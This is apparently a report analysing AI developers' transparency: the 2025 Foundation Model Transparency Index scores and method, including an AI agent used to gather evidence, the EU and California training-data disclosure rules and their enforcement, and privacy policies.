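The agent was built on Anthropic's Claude 4. For each indicator, it received the definition, the rule and an example of a good answer. It could make up to ten web searches, limited to the company's official sites, and read any PDF it found. It then returned a proposed score with its evidence, links and a list of what was missing. Wan and colleagues used the evidence but ignored the proposed scores, so no published score came from an AI system.

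They compared the agent's findings with their own. On average, the agent missed information that people had found for 8 indicators per company and found additional information for 13. For five of the six companies, it found additional information for more indicators than it missed. For Alibaba, both figures were 16.

The agent's performance varied by subject. On indicators about how a company uses and supervises its released model, it found extra information for 8.7 indicators per company and missed information for 2.7. On data and computing, it found extra information for only 0.5 and missed information for 2.8. Wan and colleagues think the difference comes from where the information is. Facts about training tend to be deep inside one or two long documents that require close reading, while policies and product details are scattered over many pages, where the agent's ability to keep searching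 helps more.

The agent also returned material that looked relevant but wasn't, and often only an expert could tell the difference. Wan and colleagues don't report how often the agent returned such material, so we can't tell from their figures how much labour it would save an auditor. They conclude that agents should help human auditors, not replace them. The test used a 2025 model. Newer models would probably miss less, but an auditor would still have to check what they returned.

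The comparison also shows that careful people miss information. If a human search misses something on 13 of 100 indicators, the 2023 scores, which came from human searches, may have been somewhat too low. Companies could contest those scores, which would have corrected some of the omissions.

### The scores

The average score in 2025 was 40.69. The table gives each company's total and its coverage of three groups of indicators: how it acquires training data (12), what it discloses about risks (5), and how it monitors the model after release (7). Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists who wrote each report and links to them all.

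| Developer and model | Report written by | Total | Acquiring data | Risks | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | Company | 95 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | Company | 72 | 58% | 40% | 86% |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba-1.6 | Company | 66 | 92% | 60% | 71% |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | Index team | 46 | 25% | 60% | 57% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | Company | 41 | 33% | 20% | 43% |
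| Amazon, Nova Premier | Company | 39 | 17% | 40% | 57% |
| OpenAI, o3 | Company | 35 | 8% | 60% | 71% |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-R1 | Index team | 32 | 17% | 20% | 0% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Company | 31 | 33% | 20% | 29% |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | Index team | 26 | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral, Medium 3 | Index team | 18 | 0% | 0% | 43% |
| Midjourney, V7 | Index team | 14 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI, Grok 3 | Index team | 14 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

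Midjourney's model makes images, so it isn't an LLM. Without it the average is about 43.

Companies scored lowest on the upstream indicators, which cover what goes into a model. They averaged 9.2 of 34 points there (27%), compared with 13.8 of 30 (46%) on the model itself and 17.8 of 36 (49%) on its distribution and use.

Eight of the 13 companies satisfied none of the five indicators on the properties of their training data, which cover its size, languages and subjects, whether outsiders can access it, and whether it could be assembled again. Only IBM named the companies it licenses data from, although the press has reported many such deals. Wan and colleagues think copyright lawsuits are one reason companies disclose so little. They also argue that companies can choose to disclose more, since IBM satisfied all 34 upstream indicators while Mistral and Midjourney satisfied none. That is partly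 convincing, but IBM put the cost of its model at about $10 million, and the companies with the most expensive models have more to lose by explaining how they made them. Google told the team that computing figures, combined with other details, could help competitors and attackers work out its methods.

Twelve of the thirteen companies published results on what their models can do, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published results on risks at the time of release. Nine listed the risks they had considered, and five named the outside parties they had hired to test for them. Eight listed the safeguards they had trained into the model, and five said which risk each one addresses. Only Anthropic and OpenAI published results on whether their safeguards work, though IBM also earned that point by explaining why it hadn't measured this. No company published enough for an outsider to repeat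 a test of its safeguards. Companies have a commercial reason to disclose capabilities more readily than risks, because good capability scores sell a product and a published risk can turn up in a lawsuit.

Seven companies published risk thresholds. IBM's is unusually concrete. The company holds the release of any model that averages below 0.8 on AttaQ, IBM's own safety test. AttaQ covers harms such as discrimination, violence and leaks of personal information, so IBM's threshold is quite different from the catastrophic-risk thresholds that California requires of large developers.

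Companies averaged 43% on monitoring after release, which includes rewards for finding flaws, legal protection for outside testers and procedures for reporting incidents, and four companies scored zero. They averaged 25% on usage data and 29% on the model's impact, meaning the products and people that use it. No company gave detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model. Anthropic came closest to describing what people use its model for, with an analysis of a million conversations.

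The three accountability indicators cover bodies that review a model before release, protection for whistleblowers, and promises to governments. Wan and colleagues don't chart this group separately, but subtracting the points for the groups they do chart from the downstream total leaves 21 of a possible 39 points, or 54%. A company can earn the point for a review body by disclosing that it has none, so this score doesn't show how many companies have one.

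The five companies that release their models' weights averaged 50, compared with 35 for the rest, but IBM and AI21 Labs account for the whole lead. The other three (Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta) averaged about 30. The team scored every member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, except Microsoft, and the five totals fell between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suspect that big companies want to avoid a bad score but gain little from a very good one.

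### Sorting the 100 indicators into four domains

A reader who wants to know about safety or personal information has to regroup the index's supply-chain indicators, which the published rules make possible. The table below counts each indicator once and sorts it by its full rule instead of its title. The last column gives the number that IBM satisfied.

| Domain | Indicators | What they cover | IBM |
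|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 18 | Sources, licences, human and synthetic data, processing, size and mix | 18 |
| Personal information | 3 | User data in training, notice to users, retention and deletion | 3 |
| Safety | 26 | Risks, safeguards, thresholds, outside testing, rules on use | 24 |
| Governance | 18 | Oversight, whistleblowers, incidents, feedback, usage and impact | 16 |
| None of the four | 35 | Computing, cost, design, access, capabilities, release | 34 |

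Thirty-five of the 100 indicators fit no domain. Nine cover computing power, including the energy, carbon and water used in training. Four cover the stages, goals and cost of training and the release of training code. Four cover the model's design, four cover what it can do, and four cover who gets access to it. Seven cover release, including the change log and the terms of use. The last three cover the style of the model's answers, its standing instructions, and whether users can see its reasoning.

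These indicators can change a developer's total considerably. Writer satisfied all nine on computing and Anthropic satisfied none, which accounts for 9 of the 26 points between them. That part of the gap is irrelevant to a reader who cares only about safety.

Some placements are debatable. The indicator on which products supply user data for training could move from personal information to training data, leaving two indicators under personal information. The five indicators on acceptable-use policies, a developer's rules for its users, are under safety because such rules are a safeguard. Moving them to governance would give safety 21 indicators and governance 23. Eleven of the 18 governance indicators concern usage and impact, so a narrower definition of governance that excluded effects on society would leave seven.

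Every version of the list has few indicators on personal information. Even the one on retention and deletion is mostly about how a developer removes someone's data from the training set on request and how soon the deletion affects the model. OpenAI earned this point, but Anthropic didn't because it left unclear how a deletion request would affect the data for models already in training or planned. Wan and colleagues found that the privacy policies of Alibaba, Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI also didn't explain whether and how such a request removes data from the training set.

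Several other rules mention personal information only as an example, so a developer can earn those points without listing leaks of personal details among its risks or describing a filter that removes such details from training data. No indicator covers whether staff read conversations, which other companies receive them, or how the developer handles children's data. Because the domain has three indicators, a single answer changes a company's coverage by 33 percentage points. IBM's perfect score in this domain includes two points for stating that it doesn't train on customers' prompts. That statement is useful, but a developer that does train on conversations has far more to explain.

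Within the safety indicators, companies disclosed much more about acceptable-use policies and protections in products than about testing for risks and safeguards in the model itself. They averaged 72% on the ten indicators about policies and products, and 35% on the ten about the model.

### The fall from 58 to 41

In the 2025 edition, the average score was 17 points lower than a year earlier. Much of that drop has causes other than a decline in transparency, which was the edition's headline finding.

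About two-thirds of the fall in the overall average comes from a change in which companies were scored. The nine developers scored in both years had an average that fell by only 5 or 6 points, from about 55 to 49. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5, while the five companies that left the index had averaged more than 60.

The way the team gathered answers changed too. All nine developers wrote their own reports in 2024, but Anthropic and Mistral didn't in 2025. Among the seven that wrote their own reports both times, the average score fell by less than 2 points, but some individual scores changed much more. IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16, while Meta lost 29 and OpenAI lost 14.

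Even these comparisons use scores from two different lists. Only 9 of the 100 indicators are unchanged. Another 36 are altered, split or merged versions of old ones, and 55 are new. Some changes made points harder to earn. A test now counts as reproducible only if outsiders have open code and prompts, and no developer earned the new point for disclosing how far the training data overlaps with the test questions. Other changes should have helped companies, such as the limit to five data sources. The team also dropped some questions that companies had answered badly. Hugging Face's *Responsible AI resources* reproduces an older indicator on the copyright status of training data, and the 2025 list has no indicator devoted to that. It's hard to say whether the changes raised or lowered the average overall.

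Wan and colleagues know that the totals aren't directly comparable, and they argue for a real decline on other grounds. Seven of the nine returning companies scored lower, and fewer companies cooperated. The share of contacted companies that wrote reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. These percentages overstate the change a little because more companies were contacted in 2025, but the number of reports still halved, from 14 to 7.

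Their best evidence is a set of companies that stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before:

- AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 (1.2 trillion tokens, or pieces of words) and nothing in 2025. It also stopped giving figures for computing, energy and carbon.
- OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 and no provider in 2025. Its account of how it enforces its usage rules shrank from a full description of reviewers, automated checks and bans to a remark about refusing some image requests.
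- Meta had described in a technical report which behaviours it trained Llama 2 to avoid. It published no technical report for Llama 4. It also stopped giving the number of chips it used, though it still named the type.

Stricter rules can't explain these cases. The old rule on data size, printed in Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024), required a figure to one significant digit, and the 2025 rule requires the same precision. AI21 Labs would have met either rule by repeating the kind of answer it gave before. Other cases are less clear. Mistral lost the point for open weights because its 2025 flagship was a closed model, which is a change of product more than a withdrawal of information. These are also selected examples. A fairer test would have totaled the nine companies' gains and losses on the nine unchanged indicators, but Wan and colleagues don't give that total.

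The headline claim is broader than the evidence supports. Meta, OpenAI and Mistral disclosed less about their flagship models in 2025 than in 2024, while IBM and Writer disclosed more. But the six companies scored in all three editions averaged about 7 points higher in 2025 than in 2023, mostly because AI21 Labs rose by 41 points and Amazon by 27. Meta and OpenAI had the highest scores of the six in 2023 and the lowest in 2025.

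### What one point is worth

Every indicator has equal weight, so one about whistleblower policy counts as much as one about the numerical precision at which a company serves its model. The number of indicators on a topic therefore determines the topic's weight. Data acquisition carries 12 points and accountability 3, whether or not anyone thinks data acquisition matters four times as much. Any other weights would also need justifying, and equal ones are at least easy to understand. But a reader with a particular concern will learn more from the individual answers than from the total.

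The answers behind two equal points can differ greatly in substance. IBM earned one for breaking down the cost of its model into data processing, experiments, the final training run and later refinement. It earned another, for listing its safeguards, with one sentence: "Safety risks are addressed during the SFT phase of alignment." (SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, is further training on example answers.)

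A developer can also earn points on several related indicators by disclosing one fact. IBM said it hadn't acquired new data from human workers, and this earned it the points for naming the sources of such data, for the instructions given to the workers, and for their pay and conditions. A company that does employ such workers has to publish all of that information to get the same three points.

By one count, 16 of IBM's 95 points came from answers of this general kind, in which it said that it doesn't do something, lacks the information or can't share it. About ten of these answers give a fact about IBM, such as that it has no tool for detecting text its models wrote. The other six leave the public without the information, including three on usage data, which IBM says it can't see. A reader who sees IBM's 80% score for usage data might expect some usage figures. But the team refused IBM the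 point for naming its biggest enterprise customers, because it judged that IBM could have identified them from its contracts. Without these 16 points, IBM would have 79, still ahead of Writer's unadjusted 72.

The effort a company puts into reporting also affects its score. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and those that left it to the team averaged 25. This is partly because a company can disclose new information in its report, while the team can only find what is already public. On 59% of the upstream indicators, only companies that wrote their own reports earned a point. But these companies may also be more open in general. To test this, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that depend on something already public, such as released weights or a change log. Companies that wrote reports satisfied 4.6 of the six on average, and the others 3.5, so both explanations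 are probably right.

This reward for effort is partly deserved, since a fact published in a report for the index becomes public. But it makes scores hard to compare between the two groups. Anthropic scored 46 on a report the team wrote. Its staff replied to the draft at length, but the company might have scored higher with a report of its own. The low scores of companies that ignored the team are best read as minimums.

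Like any disclosure audit, the index doesn't verify the answers. IBM reports that it trained its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3.0 model on 768 chips for 832,102 chip-hours over 120 days, but 768 chips running continuously would reach that total in about 45 days. Pauses or periods with fewer chips running could explain the difference, but the rules don't require an explanation, and IBM received all the points. The index also lists IBM's model as Granite 3.3, while the answers on computing, energy and risk tests are about Granite 3.0.

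Readers can notice such things only because the team publishes each answer with its score and the reason for the score. The Stanford institutes that house the index have partnerships with several companies it scores, including IBM and Google. Wan and colleagues disclose this and state that it didn't affect the scoring. Because the answers are public, anyone who doubts that can rescore IBM's 100 answers.

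## Training data: checking published summaries against the EU template

Companies did worst on the index's questions about what goes into a model. The index is voluntary, but EU law requires companies to publish a summary of their training data and provides a template for it. An auditor can check a published summary against the template field by field, as researchers at Trinity College Dublin have been doing since January 2026.

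### The template, field by field

The EU template is an annex to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). It covers data from every stage of training, including the later stages that refine a model's behaviour.

In the first part, the developer gives its name and contact details, the versions of the model that the summary covers, and the date each version reached the EU market. If it made the model by modifying someone else's, it names that model and links to its summary. It then states which kinds of content it used and ticks a box for the amount of each. The boxes for text are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion, so one model in the middle box could have used up to 10,000 times as much text as another. The middle box for images runs from 1 million to 1 billion, and the one for audio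 or video from 10,000 to 1 million hours.

The developer also describes the types of content (news, source code, social media comments and so on) and the languages, and gives the month it last collected data. It doesn't have to disclose how much data came from each source. The index is stricter and requires the share of each main language.

The second part is a list of sources, and the detail required depends on the kind of source.

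**Public datasets** are collections that someone else compiled and that anyone can download free. The best known is Common Crawl, an archive of web pages updated with periodic snapshots. The developer must name and link to every "large" dataset, meaning any that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its kind used in training. For example, a developer that used a trillion tokens of public text would have to name and link to each text dataset of more than 30 billion tokens, but would only have to describe the smaller ones in general terms.

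Developers disclose much less about **private datasets**. A developer says whether it has licensed data from rights holders and whether the licences cover text, images or something else, but it doesn't have to name the licensors. The European Commission reasons that the rights holders already know, because they signed the contract. That reasoning works for a newspaper that licensed its own archive, but less well for a writer whose publisher or collecting society signed for her. For other private datasets, such as those from data brokers, the developer lists the ones that are publicly known and describes the rest in general terms.

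**Crawled data** is content that crawlers run by the developer, or on its behalf, copied from websites. This field is the most demanding. The developer names the crawlers and explains what they are for, when they ran and how they treat paywalls and opt-outs. It also describes the types of site they visited and lists the top 10% of crawled domains (such as example.com) by amount of content supplied. Small and medium-sized companies can list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The Commission recommends but doesn't require that developers answer rights holders who ask about unlisted domains.

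Under the EU template, Common Crawl doesn't count as crawled data because a third party compiled it. A developer that took all its web pages from Common Crawl could leave the list of domains empty and still fill in the template correctly.

Under **User data**, the developer answers yes or no to whether it trained on users' conversations with its AI models, and to whether it trained on user data from its other products, such as email or social media. If it used data from other products, it describes those products. The form has no field for the amount of user data or for whether users agreed to its use.

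For **synthetic data**, the developer names any model on the market that generated it and gives some information about any others, including its own unreleased models. The last field covers all other data, such as books the developer scanned itself or examples that paid workers wrote.

The third part covers data processing. The developer states whether it has signed the EU's Code of Practice, how it respected opt-outs from copying, and what it did to remove illegal content. It may withhold the details of its methods.

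Developers must publish the summary on their official website, and everywhere they distribute the model, by the day the model reaches the EU market. One summary can cover several models if it names them all and its contents would be identical for each. The AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but it won't check whether a particular book or song was in the training data.

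### California's AB 2013

California's law on training data, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI released to Californians since the start of 2022, including free products, with no exemption for small companies or open models (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). Developers must post, on their own website, a "high-level summary" covering 12 topics. The table compares some of these topics with the EU's requirements.

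| Subject | EU template | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | One of three ranges for each kind of content | Number of data points, with ranges allowed |
| Sources | Large public datasets by name, and the top domains crawled | Sources or owners of the datasets |
| Licensed data | Whether there are licences, and for what kind of content | Whether the developer bought or licensed datasets |
| Copyright | How the developer respects opt-outs | Whether the data includes protected material |
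| Personal information | Whether the developer trained on users' data, and from which products | Whether the data includes personal information |
| Format | Fixed form | Up to the developer |

Unlike the EU template, AB 2013 requires developers to state whether their training data contains copyrighted material and whether it contains personal information. For a model trained on much of the web, both answers are almost certain to be yes, and a yes doesn't identify whose work or personal information the data contains.

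*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how legislators weakened the bill after industry objections. They replaced "a description" of the datasets with "a high-level summary", allowed ranges in place of figures, and narrowed the law from AI in general to generative AI. They didn't make any agency responsible for it. The law would most likely be enforced through the state's Unfair Competition Law, under which the penalty is at most $2,500 per violation. The state's Justice Department has since asked for money to monitor and enforce the duty.

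The first documents gave little detail. OpenAI's lists public data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, but names no datasets. Google published one short statement covering all its generative AI, from advertising to its Gemini models. The company acknowledges that the data may include copyrighted material and personal information. Anthropic tried to address every topic and gave the most detail. Shen and colleagues judge that none of the three documents is specific enough to protect anyone's copyright or personal data.

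xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued on 29 December 2025 to stop the law. It argued that California was forcing it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, and taking its trade secrets without compensation, in breach of the Fifth. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case proceeds. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, which a state can regulate more freely than other speech. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, he accepted that xAI had a right to sue but found its claim about trade secrets too abstract. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked the state's lawyer where the power to demand information ends. The court had published no decision by 28 November, so the duty still applies. Even a win for xAI at this stage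 would bring only temporary relief.

### From a summary to a grade

In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) turned the EU template into a system for scoring the summaries that developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models publish. Blankvoort and Pandit belong to the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin. Gahntz works for Mozilla, which paid for the study and has a public position on openness in AI.

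They broke the template into 242 metrics, each a single question, like an indicator in the index. Seven of the eight sections follow the template: general information (54 metrics), public datasets (26), private datasets (27), crawled data (46), user data (14), synthetic and other data (28) and processing (17). The eighth has 30 metrics about the document as a whole, such as whether it is easy to find and shows its version.

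Each metric also belongs to one of six quality dimensions. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up a transparency score. Accessibility and comprehension make up a usefulness score, which is meant to measure whether stakeholders could act on the information.

A metric earns 1 if the answer is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it isn't. The evaluator multiplies this by a weight. Giving the date of the last update has a weight of 1, and providing the list of crawled domains has a weight of 25. Suppose an invented developer runs its own crawlers, describes them fairly well, names them loosely and leaves out the list of domains. Using six real metrics and their real weights, its crawled-data section might look like this:

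| Metric | Dimension | Weight | Score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names identify specific crawlers | Clarity | 15 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| Period of collection given | Completeness | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| Types of website described | Completeness | 13 | 1 | 13 |
| List of top domains provided | Completeness | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Crawler behaviour explained for non-experts | Comprehension | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| List of domains easy to reach | Accessibility | 25 | 0 | 0 |

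The first four rows give a transparency score of 27.5 out of 60 (46%), and the last two give a usefulness score of 10 out of 35 (29%). Without weights, the transparency score would have been 63%. The developer loses points twice for the missing list, because it counts as both absent and inaccessible.

This example pools the weighted points. Blankvoort and colleagues describe averaging the dimensions and then the sections, but their published figures fit pooling better. The document section for SmolLM3, a small model from Hugging Face, scored 68.97% for transparency, which is 20 points out of 29. Averaging its four dimensions would give 71.7%. The overall scores aren't plain averages of the sections either, since SmolLM3's eight transparency scores average 86.3% and its published total is 82.5%. With pooling, sections with many heavily weighted questions count for more.

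Grading leaves out questions that don't apply. A developer that truthfully says it ran no crawlers gets 100% for that section with one short answer, while one that crawled extensively has dozens more questions on which it can lose points. This is a fair way to test whether a developer filled in the form, but it means a high grade can reflect a simple training process as much as candor.

Second, outsiders can't verify some metrics, such as whether the developer described every crawler it used. Full marks on that metric can only mean that the evaluators had no reason to doubt the answer. Also, one evaluator did all the scoring and the other checked it, so the absence of recorded disagreement is weaker evidence of reliable scoring than the index's 89% agreement between two independent scorers.

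### Five documents, then 39, then 80

In January 2026, five months after the duty to publish summaries began, Blankvoort and colleagues searched for them and found five documents. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, the companies they checked first.

Apertus, a family of open models from the Swiss AI Initiative, scored highest of the five, with 92.9% for transparency and 97.1% for usefulness. Bria AI, Hugging Face and SpeakLeash, a Polish-language project, scored 82% to 88% for transparency. SpeakLeash scored lower for usefulness, at 71%, partly because it had crawled websites and got no points for the accessibility of that information. The fifth document, a "data summary" for Microsoft's Phi-4, scored 33% for transparency and 25% for usefulness. It followed the template's structure but did not claim to be the legal summary. In answer to a question about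 its data, Microsoft wrote that it follows the laws on personal information.

The AI Office's power to enforce the duty began on 2 August. Five days later, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported a much larger collection of summaries, which now included most of the big American developers. By early December, the lab's running list of results, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had 80 summaries, with 64 graded and 16 awaiting grades. It listed 46 models as missing a summary.

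The number of summaries the lab found and the number missing both doubled between August and December. The lab had found summaries for 66% of the entries on its two lists in August and 63% in December. These percentages are rough because one summary can cover several models. Twelve of the 16 summaries not yet graded are Microsoft's, and several of those are for old models, such as Phi-1 and Phi-2, that don't need a summary until August 2027.

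The count of 46 missing summaries is also uncertain, and the lab calls it preliminary. Some may exist where nobody has looked, since the lab found several summaries only by accident, including one that OpenAI had put on a general help page about the AI Act. Whether others count as missing depends on how the lab reads the rules. For example, OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, which might be acceptable if the two share their training data, although the summary should then name both. Alibaba and Moonshot, two leading Chinese developers, appear on neither list. If their recent models are on the EU market without summaries, the number missing is higher than 46.

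Google has the most entries on the list of missing summaries, with 14, followed by Anthropic with six. Both have published summaries for some of their best-known models, so neither is refusing to publish them altogether.

### What the leading developers left vague

The grades below come from the lab's December list.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
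| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |

These grades are more generous than school marks. In the January study, a score of 33% earned a D and a score of 71% earned a C+, so a C presumably falls between the two. No graded summary from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Amazon or xAI got above a C+ for either score.

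Apertus earned its A partly by following the template closely and marking every field that didn't apply. It also had less to explain, because most of the January scorecard's questions about crawled, user and synthetic data didn't apply to it. Of the four teams the researchers contacted, only the Swiss one replied, and it promised to address the problems they had found when it published its next summary. The summary for Apertus 1.5 nevertheless got a B+ for transparency.

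In August, the AI Accountability Lab reported that no developer had listed the websites it crawled, although the template requires the top domains. Some, including Mistral, hadn't named their crawlers. These fields are mandatory, so having more to explain doesn't excuse omitting them.

Most developers said they used Common Crawl but did not say which version, and it is not clear whether this breaks the rules. The template requires an "identifier/name" and a link, which the lab interprets as including the snapshot's date. This interpretation makes sense because without the date nobody can tell which pages were in the data. For example, a blogger who deleted her site in 2022 would want to know whether the developer used a snapshot from 2021 or 2025.

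Other answers contain little information. The lab quotes Anthropic's statement that "some data was collected up to" a certain date, and Microsoft's that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content. Google published one document for a family of models, even where the lab thought the models differed significantly. Anthropic and Mistral wrote separate summaries for models in the same family, and these often showed real differences. xAI's section on removing illegal content described no relevant measures, not even for child sexual abuse material, which the template gives as an example.

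### IBM's two results

IBM came first in the general index with 95 out of 100 and satisfied every indicator on training data. Yet the lab's December list of missing summaries includes four entries from IBM's Granite 4 series. Both audits can be right, although their results seem to conflict.

The two audits cover different models. The index scored Granite 3.3, IBM's flagship in May 2025. If that model was on the EU market before August 2025, it doesn't need a summary until August 2027. The audits were also about a year apart, and a company can become less open in that time, as Meta did between two editions of the index. The index team checked whether certain facts were public anywhere, including in the report that IBM wrote for it, while the lab looks for a specific document for each model, on the EU's form. IBM could have published plenty about Granite 4 in technical papers and still be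 on the lab's list of missing summaries.

The lab may also have overlooked IBM's summaries. If they don't exist, IBM's record of openness doesn't excuse their absence, because Article 53 requires the summary itself. An author who wants to know about Granite 4.2 can't rely on answers about an older model.

Writer came second in the index with Palmyra X5, which the lab also lists as lacking a summary. But Palmyra X5 was already out by May 2025, so Writer too may have until 2027 to publish one, and the lab may have listed the model too early.

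xAI and Midjourney, which tied for last place in the index with 14 points each, have both now published EU summaries. xAI's summary for Grok 4.5 got two Cs, and Midjourney's got a D and a D+. Two companies that disclosed very little voluntarily have therefore disclosed something under a legal duty, though they haven't done it well.

### Three fallacies and a different complaint

Shen and colleagues finished their paper in January 2026, when there were almost no published summaries to check. Two of them, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, also worked on the index, so they aren't opposed to disclosure. The paper argues that policymakers make three mistakes about disclosure, which the researchers call "disclosure fallacies".

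A law's disclosure requirements can fall short of its purpose. Shen and colleagues rank disclosures by how much they reveal. Descriptions of the data rank lowest. Next is "membership access", which lets someone submit a document and learn whether it was in the training data. Access to part or all of the data ranks highest. A novelist who wants to know whether a developer used her book needs membership access, which neither the EU nor California requires.

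The template supports this, since even a perfect summary wouldn't list her book. But the ranking obscures one exception. If a summary identifies a public dataset precisely, she can download it, or find someone who has, and search it for her book, which is close to having membership access. This is why leaving out the version of Common Crawl matters so much. She can't do this for licensed data or data from the developer's own crawlers, so the gap there is as wide as Shen and colleagues fear.

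The second mistake is to assume that companies will comply, and comply truthfully, without serious enforcement. The paper compares AI disclosures to American food labels. In 1994, government sampling found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content, and from 1998 to 2008 the Food and Drug Administration won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. The paper expected the EU to do better than California because it has a named enforcer and large fines.

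The counts mostly fit that prediction. The number of documents rose from five in January to 39 within days of the enforcement date. Some of the rise came from new models and better searching, but it is unlikely that so many big companies published then by coincidence. In August most summaries got about a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness, and the December grades for the big developers are much the same. So far the threat of fines seems to have done more to get summaries published than to make them detailed. This could change if the AI Office, which is looking into compliance, makes a company rewrite its summary. The grades are little help in judging whether the summaries are truthful, because the lab has no access to the data either.

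The third mistake is to assume that disclosure leads to change. Readers may not understand it, customers may have no better product to switch to, and companies may find a way to comply without changing. When American food makers had to declare sesame, more products began to list it, because declaring too much is less risky for a company than declaring too little. Similarly, Google's statement that its data may include copyrighted and personal material is probably accurate, but it is too broad to help anyone choose between products.

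The three counts cannot settle this point because they only measure documents. An auditor would need to know whether any developer dropped a source, or any customer changed supplier, because of a summary. Customers do have some alternatives, such as Bria, whose summary describes training only on licensed data, but Bria is of little use to a customer who needs the most capable chatbot.

In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) agrees that the early disclosures are vague and borrows the phrase "transparency theater" for them. But he doesn't think more detail about the contents would be enough, because a list of what is in a dataset doesn't explain why it is there. People build datasets through a long series of improvised choices, and the documents they write afterwards make those choices seem orderly and inevitable. In his example, outsiders don't know how a developer's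 web crawler decides which pages to fetch first, and research suggests that such decisions can favour older, well-connected sites in English.

The EU template has fields for a crawler's purpose and behaviour, and for how a developer selected part of a public dataset, but none for data the developer considered and rejected. A summary could therefore earn an A+ without mentioning rejected data. This is a weakness of the template for anyone worried about bias.

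For copyright and privacy, though, the lab's findings suggest that more detail would help. A newspaper trying to block a crawler needs the crawler's name, not the developer's reasons, and the August summaries failed on simple facts like this. Orr may be right that more detail wouldn't be enough, but nobody has yet seen what a full set of detailed summaries from the leading developers would achieve.

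### The case for confidentiality

Developers have a serious argument for keeping training data secret. Rival companies can buy similar chips and hire similar engineers, so the choice of data helps set a model apart. In its lawsuit, xAI describes its datasets as "valuable precisely because they are not public", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In its appeal, the company adds that even a partial account of its sources could show competitors what to collect. It also says that AB 2013 does little for consumers, in which case the law would mainly benefit xAI's rivals.

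California replies that the law calls only for high-level descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. Jacqui Irwin, who wrote the bill, wanted consumers to be able to "compare competing systems and services", according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. The summaries published so far are too general for that. Accepting vaguer summaries would weaken xAI's complaint, but it would also weaken the state's own case for the law.

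The EU tried to settle in its template what developers can keep secret. They don't have to reveal the mix of data, the names of licensors or the details of their filtering. Competitors would probably most like to know these things, so the argument for secrecy is strong. It is weaker for the name of a crawler, which many website owners can already see in their server records, and for the date of a Common Crawl snapshot that anyone can download. The list of domains falls in between, because most of the largest sites would surprise nobody but a long list could lead a rival to useful smaller ones. The Commission weighed that risk and decided to require the list anyway, so a developer that disagrees should challenge the rule instead of leaving the field blank.

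Fear of copyright lawsuits probably also explains some of the silence. Shen and colleagues point out that a company might rationally risk a small penalty for saying too little in order to avoid a far larger one for infringement. California's penalty of $2,500 per violation is unlikely to change that calculation, though the EU's far larger maximum fine might.

Developers haven't always publicly cited secrecy as their reason for not publishing summaries. Blankvoort and colleagues recount that when the news site Euractiv asked about the missing summaries in January 2026, Google and OpenAI replied that they were working on understanding the requirements, and Mistral didn't respond. The template had been public for six months by then, and a Polish volunteer project had already filled it in. Along with non-commercial projects, the German company Aleph Alpha, which sells AI to businesses and governments,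 got one of the best transparency grades, an A+ for its Kolibri-1 model.

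## Personal information: comparing privacy policies

The EU template has a yes-or-no question about training on users' conversations, and the general index has three indicators on personal information. An auditor who wants to know more has to read privacy policies. Companies write these mainly for their customers, so the policies cover people who use a chatbot much better than people whose details were already in its training data.

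### People who never used the product

LLM developers get some personal information from users, who type it, upload it in files or connect accounts such as their email. They get other personal information from data they scrape from the web or buy. A woman whose employer, photo captions and old forum posts are on public pages may be in that data without ever having used a chatbot. She has no account, so she has no settings to change and little reason to have read the developer's policy.

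An audit has to treat these two flows separately, because a developer could let every user opt out of training and still have scraped the details of millions of people it never asked. The law also treats them differently. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, note that the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), the broadest state privacy law in the US, excludes most publicly available personal information. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers this information and requires companies to have a legal basis for using it.

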